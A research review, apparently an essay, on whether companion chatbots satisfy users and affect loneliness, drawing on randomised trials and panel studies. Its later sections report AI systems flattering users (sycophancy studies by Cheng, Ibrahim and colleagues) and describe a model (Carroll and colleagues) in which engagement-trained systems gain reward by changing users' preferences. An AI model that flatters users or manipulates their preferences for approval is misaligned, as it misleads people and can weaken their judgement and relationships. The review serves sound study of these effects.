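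Use and satisfaction may be only loosely related. *Does frequency of use enhance ChatGPT user satisfaction?* (2026) found that, among 12,295 ChatGPT users, frequency of use did not reliably predict satisfaction after controlling for how capable people thought ChatGPT was and how much they liked interacting with AI. Frequent users may still have been more satisfied than others. In the study's model, those two opinions are steps between use and satisfaction. If frequent use makes people think more highly of ChatGPT, and that opinion makes them more satisfied, controlling for the opinion removes this effect from the estimate.

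A short search in English, Indonesian and Korean found no study that asked chatbot users matching questions about what they sought and what they obtained. Without such a study, there are no correlations to compare with those reported for television news in 1980, and no average gaps to show whether users get more or less than they want. Liu and colleagues came fairly close by asking separately why users started and why they continued, but a list of reasons does not measure how far each one was satisfied.

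### Expecting too much and expecting too little

Evidence on whether chatbots live up to people's hopes is mixed. *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of whether young adults accept love between humans and AI, describes users who expected a lot from AI partners and felt let down. They found the chatbots rigid and predictable, complained when a chatbot said something out of character, and got little help with real problems. Disappointment made them less keen to continue. In such cases engagement metrics work as their defenders hope, because people who get less than they sought lose interest.

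De Freitas and colleagues also found the opposite error. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a separate paper from their study of goodbyes, they found that people reported more relief from loneliness with a companion than they had forecast.

The expectancy-value model multiplies a person's belief that a chatbot can provide something by the value they place on it, so people who underestimate a chatbot will seek less from it. Suppose a lonely man values company at 3 but rates his belief that a chatbot can provide it at only 1. He seeks company from it with a strength of 3. If he knew that it would relieve his loneliness as well as it does for others, his belief might be 3 and the strength 9. As it is, he may never download the app, although he would have found it rewarding. Low demand can therefore understate how rewarding a chatbot would be, and heavy use can overstate it.

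The two findings are compatible, partly because expecting something is different from wanting it. Suppose that before her first evening on the app, Dora rates how much she wants it to make her feel less lonely at 6 out of 7, but how much she expects it to do so at only 2. Afterwards, she rates the relief she got at 4, which is two points more than she expected and two points less than she wanted. A company that asked only about expectations would report that the app exceeded them, while a researcher who asked only about gratifications sought would report a shortfall.

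## What trials and panel studies found about use, satisfaction and well-being

Randomised trials can come closer than surveys of current users to showing how people would have felt without a chatbot, because researchers assign participants to groups at random. Some trials compare one kind of chatbot with another, while others compare a chatbot with a person, another activity or no chatbot, so they measure different effects. Panel studies survey the same people more than once and cover longer periods, but participants choose how much they use chatbots.

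### Relief after fifteen minutes

The most favourable results come from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to an AI companion and report how lonely they felt. They conclude that only talking to another person reduced loneliness as much. They also varied the chatbot's manner. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced loneliness slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. In a further study, people talked to the friendly chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely.

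If people had reported relief just because they were taking part in a study about loneliness, those who used the useless chatbot should have reported it too. So the relief seems real, and it depends on how the chatbot responds.

The drop in loneliness may not last, though. Suppose Dora's loneliness score is 60 when she opens her app each evening and 50 when she closes it an hour later. A study that measured her loneliness before and after each session would correctly record a ten-point fall every day for a month, while one that compared the first evening with the last would correctly find no change.

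### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues followed people for longer, in a four-week trial where participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of the 2,028 British adults they had surveyed about using AI for company, 1,996 had at least one conversation in the trial and 1,820 finished it.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. To control how relationship-seeking the replies were, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Adding the vector at full strength (+1) produced a chatbot that joked, claimed feelings and invited closeness, while subtracting it (−1) produced a cold, formal one. The other versions were set at +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal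 matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to the results.

The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones, averaged over the month. All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
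| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warmer versions fell by about 3 points and ratings of the colder versions rose by nearly 4. A company that chose between them based on first-session ratings would overestimate the warmer version's eventual lead almost threefold.

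The moderately warm version, at +0.5, scored highest for being engaging and for attachment, while the warmest put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a setting of +0.28, fairly close to that peak.

Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, and the gap between warmer and colder versions widened by roughly another point a week. People also felt less understood over time. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once for the same pay. In all, 44% stayed to say goodbye. Participants were not clearly more likely to do so with warmer versions than with colder ones, so the goodbyes only partly support the sadness ratings.

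Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Emotional health was the same with warmer and colder versions, to within about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health differed by 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warmer version, but this also faded. Most participants (93%) agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

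This is strong evidence that making a chatbot warmer neither helped nor harmed people much over a month. It is weaker evidence about the effects of using a chatbot at all, because everyone in the trial used one. To examine those effects, Kirk and colleagues relied on a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

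Compared with them, people who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with about the same emotional health (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Those who discussed policy ended slightly better off, by 0.09. The published margin of error for the 0.09 figure runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Within the main trial, which did assign topics at random, people who discussed personal matters ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may not harm people directly but may take up time they could use better.

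The trial also can't separate warmth from flattery, so participants may have liked being agreed with as much as they liked the friendliness. In tests of the steered model across a slightly wider range of settings than participants experienced, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Averages can hide people who respond differently from most, so Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend to each person's ratings. They were looking for the split between wanting and liking seen in addiction research. They measured liking by the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by the weekly sadness rating. They then sorted people into profiles by whether each trend rose or fell. The last column of the table, calculated from their totals, shows how many people would fit each profile if the two trends were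 unrelated.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of people | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% | 40% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% | 13% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% | 19% |
| Dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% | 28% |

Liking fell for 41% of people and sadness rose for 68%. If these trends were unrelated, 28% of people would be expected to show both, but the figure in the last row is lower, at 23.0%. If anything, liking and wanting tended to move together.

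Random variation accounts for some of the people in all four rows. Each person gave at most four sadness ratings, and the main analysis counted any upward trend. A participant who rated her sadness at 40, 43, 39 and 44, and whose liking fell from 70 to 69, would probably be placed in the dependency row with someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 90. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the average. Because average sadness rose, someone whose ratings stayed flat could still count as wanting the chatbot more.

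Comparing the randomised groups avoids much of this problem, since random variation affects the warmer and colder versions alike. The odds of fitting the dependency profile were 1.28 times as high with a warmer version. That is about 25% of people with a warmer version against 21% with a colder one, or one extra person for every 23. The p-value was 0.025 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one, at one extra person for every 11.

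Even so, this contrast may add little to the averages. On average, liking fell for the warmer versions and rose for the colder ones, so more people with warm chatbots would be counted in a "liking down" row even if warmth had no effect on how their sadness changed. Novelty wearing off could produce that result without anyone becoming dependent.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot and, with it, some paid work. The higher intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting, and it appeared only after repeated conversations, while a single conversation made no clear difference a month later. But people don't always act on their intentions, and because the researchers scheduled the sessions, they could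 not observe whether anyone used the chatbot more.

"Dependency" is therefore a strong label for this profile. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots found no proof of true attachment or behavioural addiction.

### Time spent in the MIT and OpenAI trial

Another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), let people decide how much to use the chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They collected more than 300,000 messages, about eleven per person per day, and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional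 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used.

That second finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants were randomly assigned a voice but chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier because of the break-up. Adjusting for loneliness before the trial wouldn't solve this, because the break-up came later.

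An earlier version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported differences between voice and text after holding time spent constant. That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomising. If voice encourages people to talk for longer, people who type for twenty minutes may be keener users than people who talk for twenty minutes. Comparing them mixes the effect of voice with differences between the people. The finding of no significant effects is safer to rely on.

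The trial had no group without a chatbot, so comparing its groups could not show whether all the versions made people somewhat less lonely or somewhat lonelier.

OpenAI and MIT published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) as a companion to the trial. It covered more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The finding about dependence is again a correlation with time spent, but the results suggest that an average across all users would reveal little about the people most likely to be affected.

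### Chatbots against people, diaries and ordinary life

Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to three groups for two weeks (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Students in the first group each texted daily with another first-year student they didn't know. The second group texted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote a sentence a day in a journal.

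Only the students who texted a person became less lonely (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, was no better for loneliness than writing in a journal, although it left students in a less negative mood.

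Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of expressed empathy doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person. The researchers suggest that being able to care for someone else is part of what makes people less lonely. Their findings fit this explanation, but they did not vary the opportunity to care for someone separately.

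The trial is also a rare test of whether people keep doing what helps them. After the two weeks, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. The option students were most likely to continue was therefore also the best one. The chatbot's place above the journal matches the effect on mood but not the effect on loneliness.

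In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either with a companion chatbot or on word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had more influence on their dealings with family and friends, but they also tended to have a stronger desire for social contact, so they weren't a random group.

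In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate more dinners alone.

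*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, among 12,365 participants, those who had been talking to AI every day rated their AI conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group rated theirs. They also spent less time in person with friends and family. A company that asked them whether they liked the conversations would have received favorable answers, even though the conversations were, on average, making them lonelier.

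One reason for caution is that a month of daily talk about personal matters might make people notice their problems more, whether they talk to a chatbot or write in a diary, and the control group did neither. People also knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes, which seems more likely to distort a rating of loneliness than a count of dinners eaten alone. Finally, the instruction applied to everyone in the group, including people who did not want to discuss their lives with a machine.

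In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and participants who took it met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, rather than for company. In their comments, they described asking other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the AI. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet may take longer, but it can also lead to a conversation. This suggests that even a chatbot that does exactly what users want can reduce their contact with other people, and neither they nor the company would easily notice.

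Two weeks after people had gone back to using AI, the difference in loneliness remained and was estimated to be somewhat larger (−0.16). This is a little puzzling, because one would expect the benefit to fade once the break ended. People may have kept up contacts they had made or revived during the break. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the increase could be due to chance.

### A year with Character.AI

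Trials of two to four weeks can't show what happens over a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about twelve months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app.

The researchers measured how intensively people used the app with a scale that combined daily time with feelings, such as being sorry if the chatbots disappeared. People who scored higher at the start were more likely to still be using the app a year later. They also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Having companionship as the main reason for using the app at the start made no clear difference to whether people stayed.

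People who used the app intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who were using it intensively a year later had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being.

Their estimates support a weaker conclusion. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 higher well-being:

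link through human contact = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The remaining link between intensity and well-being was −0.06, about three times as large as the link through human contact. Only the smaller link was statistically significant, which seems to be why the researchers treat human contact as the main explanation. But contact accounts for only about a quarter of the total link, which is small.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the questions about current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

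Only 37% of the original participants completed the second survey, mostly because the others had left the recruitment platform. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured, and intensive users with high well-being may have been particularly scarce in the second survey.

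### Whether loneliness leads to use

Reverse causation is the most obvious alternative explanation for all the correlations with heavy use. Lonely people may use chatbots more, in which case heavy users would be lonelier than others even if the chatbots helped them.

In a hypothetical example, two people would score 70 and 50 for loneliness without a companion app. The lonelier one uses the app for two hours a day, which lowers her score to 65, and the other never uses it. A survey would find that the heavy user is 15 points lonelier than the non-user, even though the app has made her 5 points less lonely.

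Loneliness probably does lead people to use AI companions. CRÉDOC (2026), a social research centre, found in a January 2026 French survey that 23% of people under 40 had an AI friend, lover or source of psychological support, and that such use was linked to distress and loneliness.

Repeated surveys give a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found signs that each influenced the other. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and such use predicted more loneliness later (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

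If both are true, lonely people could get caught in a loop, although the order of events doesn't prove cause. Someone who expects to lose her job may turn to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier in June, both because of the job. The French trial avoids this problem because it assigned the conversations at random, so it gives some independent support to the more worrying half of the loop, in which chatbot use increases loneliness.

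### Why the results differ

The table sets the studies side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable result.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Use | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes; a week | Other activities, a person | Set by researchers | — | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| Li | 2 weeks | A student, a journal | Daily; more carried on with a student | Better mood than with a journal | No less lonely than with a journal |
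| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | A one-day break | None during the break | — | Less lonely without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Set by researchers | — | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions | Chosen by users | — | No clear difference; heavy users worse off |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions | Set by researchers | Higher, but the lead shrank | No clear difference |
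| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Raised by researchers | Pleasant conversations | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |
| Hedrih on Folk and Dunn | 12 months | No assigned group | Chosen by users | — | Use and loneliness predict each other |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | No assigned group | Chosen by users | — | Slightly lower with sustained use |

Some of these results only seem to conflict. In their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after a conversation, while most of the longer studies asked about people's lives more generally. In Li's trial, students' mood improved after talking to Sam, but the same students were no less lonely two weeks later.

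The trials also differ in what they compare chatbots with. A chatbot can be better than a useless chatbot and worse than texting with a stranger. If every chatbot made people slightly lonelier, the effect would show up in the French trial but not in trials that compare one version of a chatbot with another.

Size matters as well. With two equal groups, a trial has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of about:

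detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group)

By this calculation, the smallest difference Guingrich and Graziano's trial could detect is about 0.4 standard deviations, and the same is roughly true for any two of Li's three groups. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower that figure somewhat. The French trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), gives 0.06 as the smallest difference the trial was expected to detect. The French trial could therefore clearly detect a small increase in loneliness that the smaller trials would miss. An effect can also be statistically clear in the French trial but too small for most people to notice.

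The study that increased people's chatbot use and the one that stopped it both suggest that use reduces human contact. Lost time can explain only part of this. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent at most about three and a half hours with the chatbot in a month, which is too little to displace much social contact, and a daily personal conversation need not take much longer. Talking to a chatbot may also remove the reason for calling a friend. Louis Fréget, one of the French researchers, has suggested that it could reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making people less inclined to go out or call someone.

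Using an unfamiliar chatbot may also affect a trial's results, since people may respond more strongly to a companion they have chosen. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it moved closer to their views of their own companions. This suggests that the unfamiliarity may wear off within a few weeks for people who already have a companion.

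The choice of participants is a harder problem. First-year students are surrounded by possible friends, and the Canadian researchers say that a chatbot might do more for isolated older people. Osmonbekov reports a decline in loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme, but mentions no comparison group. None of the longer trials recruited only people who had sought company from a chatbot, so there is least evidence about users like Dora.

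## Where the comparison with television fails

Researchers could learn more about users like Dora by giving them the questionnaires that Palmgreen, Rayburn and Wenner gave to television viewers. But those questionnaires suit a medium like television news, which shows everyone the same thing and doesn't react to them. A chatbot responds differently to each user, so some of the questions measure something different when a chatbot user answers them.

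### Everyone sees the same programme

Viewers who disagree about how much they learn from the evening news have watched the same broadcast, and a researcher can watch a recording of it. But two users of a companion app have had different conversations, so both may be right when they disagree about it. A researcher can average their ratings, but the result doesn't describe an experience they shared. Companies also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew, so one person's answers a month apart may describe two different products.

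Chatbots respond differently to different users, which is a problem for the expectancy-value model. The model predicts what people seek from a medium by multiplying their beliefs about it by their values. In their mid-1980s tests of the model, Palmgreen and Rayburn found that what television viewers obtained followed their beliefs about the medium and not their values. An opera broadcast is the same for every viewer, but a chatbot talks about opera more with people who bring it up, and most of them like opera. What people obtain from a chatbot therefore depends partly on their values.

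Suppose one person values opera at 3 and another at 1, and both rate their belief that television offers it at 2. The model multiplies value by belief, so it predicts that they will seek opera from television with strengths of 6 and 2. If a chatbot gives each of them as much opera as they care for, their beliefs about the chatbot might be 3 and 1, and the strengths would be 9 and 1. The first person would then seek opera nine times as strongly as the second, despite valuing it only three times as much. Chatbot users' values should also predict what they obtain, which would be easy to test.

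Still, some of the difference between users comes from the users themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 944 people who each spent five minutes telling a partner about a recent emotional experience. Beforehand, participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human stranger, and about two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random and told participants which kind they had.

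People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not clearly rate the conversation higher in other ways. Yet when another AI model scored the chatbot's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups who talked to it. As with television, people got different rewards from much the same material.

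The paper's title suggests that choosing the AI makes its support better. The experiment can't quite show this, because the researchers randomised the partner and not the choice. People who choose an AI may just enjoy talking to one.

### People know what they want before they start

Television researchers knew that what people obtain can change what they seek next time. What people want from a chatbot can change within a single conversation, and the chatbot can adapt as it does, whereas a news programme can't change halfway through to suit one viewer.

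After the five minutes, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human for a future emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% chose an AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Preference for AI also rose among people who had originally wanted a human.

Some of this looks like ordinary learning. People found the AI more supportive than they had expected, while those who had hoped for a human found the stranger less supportive than expected. A friend might have done better.

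The same paper reports a longer-term result from the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
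| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All participants used ChatGPT, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the shift. The open-ended group most resembles ordinary users, and only about 10% of its conversations were mainly for emotional support. Its interest in confiding in an AI still rose almost as much as that of the group told to discuss personal matters. Its preference for humans fell, but by too little to distinguish clearly from the change in the non-personal group.

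The groups differed at the start by more than random assignment would usually produce, possibly because more than 60% of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but I would trust the direction of the result more than its exact size. They also measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to. Rising sadness at the end of each week in the Kirk trial points in the same direction as their result.

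Researchers now have to decide when to ask people what they seek, because the answer can change as they use an AI. Suppose someone has no wish to confide in an AI at the start of a month but is confiding in one every night by the end. Confiding would count as something she sought only if the researcher used her answers from the end of the month.

### When a product changes the preferences it serves

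Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what happens when a system tries to satisfy preferences that it can also change. Standard training methods score a system's actions with one fixed set of preferences. In their model, the score depends on the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state. The total score is then:

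real-time total = R₀(a₀) + R₁(a₁) + R₂(a₂) + …

Here aₜ is what the system does at step t, and Rₜ is the score given by the person as they are at that step.

In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. The table adds up the scores over three steps, with the system showing him one at each step.

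| Whose preferences count | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If leaving Bob alone scores 0, converting him scores higher on the second row once the system optimises over more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are in this position, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The system doesn't have to plan to change anyone, because training favours whatever raises total engagement, and changing the user is one way to raise it.

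A satisfaction survey at the end of the year corresponds to the third row, in which Bob is delighted. Training a chatbot to close the gap between gratifications sought and obtained would have a similar flaw, because the chatbot could close it either by giving people more or by getting them to want less.

Holding a system to what people wanted at the start can also go wrong, though it may seem safer. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

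Good and bad influence can also produce the same numbers. If the example were piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the table would be the same but most people would judge the influence differently. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Each rule either allowed influence that people might well object to or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

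Television also changed people's tastes, but a broadcaster had to pick one schedule for everybody and couldn't watch each viewer react to it. The model shows that training on real-time reward creates an incentive to change users, but not how often chatbots have done so.

### The programme does not react

A newsreader reads the same story to every viewer, whether or not they agree with it. A chatbot has the user's views before it answers, and its developers may have trained it on users' approval, so sycophancy is a likely result.

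Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

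That second figure is weaker evidence of a bias towards agreement than the comparison on general advice. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts. Since the correct verdict was always that the poster was in the wrong, random guessing would have sided with the poster about half the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the poster in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

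The table gives the estimated difference between the flattering and the disapproving replies, in points on a seven-point scale. The first experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether people thought a human had written it.

| What people rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
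| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who chatted with the flattering version about their own disputes also trusted it more, rating it about 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for integrity. The researchers measured willingness to repair by asking people whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

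So a company that chose between the two versions by ratings or by intended return visits would pick the one that left people less willing to make up, though not necessarily worse off. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had at least judged the poster to be wrong. But in the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side, so some participants may have owed nobody an apology.

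The bigger limitation is that nobody in these experiments talked to a neutral AI, so the flattering version may have hardened people's views, or the disapproving one may have softened them. Cheng and colleagues say they left out "neutral" replies because people often took them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version, using a second AI step to remove approving language from the replies. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a neutral or a flattering AI. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. The outcomes aren't identical to those in the earlier experiments, but this suggests that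 a good part of the earlier difference came from the disapproving AI making people reconsider.

The tone of the reply didn't affect how people judged the dispute or how willing they were to resolve it. Flattery had its effect whether or not the reply was friendly. This helps separate the effects of flattery and warmth, which the Kirk trial didn't do because its warmer chatbots were also more sycophantic.

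Researchers also disagree about how much agreement is too much. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng objects that highly rated online comments and expert answers don't represent everyday conversation well, and that humans are sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they wanted to know whether AI sides with the user more than an uninvolved outsider would. They concede that no single human baseline fits every use, because people use the same AI as an adviser, a source of neutral opinions, an editor and an assistant.

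People might press the thumbs-up whether or not a reply gave them what they were seeking, so it helps to know what that was. For example, a reply that takes someone's side after a quarrel gives her comfort if she wanted it, but doesn't help her find out whether she was fair.

### Viewers can judge what they got

Scholars dispute whether people can accurately report even their motives for watching television, according to A First Look, a guide to communication theory. But a viewer who watches a comedy to relax probably knows whether it relaxed her, and a chatbot user probably knows whether a conversation cheered her up. Judging advice is harder, because people usually ask for it when they don't know the answer.

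Chatbots pose a further difficulty because their advice also shapes the user's opinion of it. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to leave his sister out of the party, he will also think its verdict is accurate. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They mentioned its objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving version.

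The models' wording may help to hide their flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that they rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user asked if they were wrong for pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

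People who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by flattery. But participants who thought a reply came from an AI changed their judgement of the dispute just as much as those who thought a human had written the same words, even though they trusted the reply less and rated it lower. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a reply had no influence.

Ibrahim and colleagues came close to comparing what people seek from AI with what they get. They asked 228 people how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI. Participants wanted much more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths from a person than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI and rated the support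 they received.

The flattering AI scored higher than the neutral version on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on recognition of people's strengths (by 0.73), which people mainly look for in friends and family. It did no better on practical information, which people want as much from an AI as from friends and family. Different people answered the questions about what they wanted and what they got, so we can't calculate the difference between the two for each person.

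Users seem at least partly aware that an AI they enjoy talking to isn't necessarily more useful. When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

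Flattery may also change how people judge the alternatives to the chatbot. In the longest of these studies, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters. Compared with people who had the neutral version, those with the flattering version felt better after conversations and found them more helpful. They also felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

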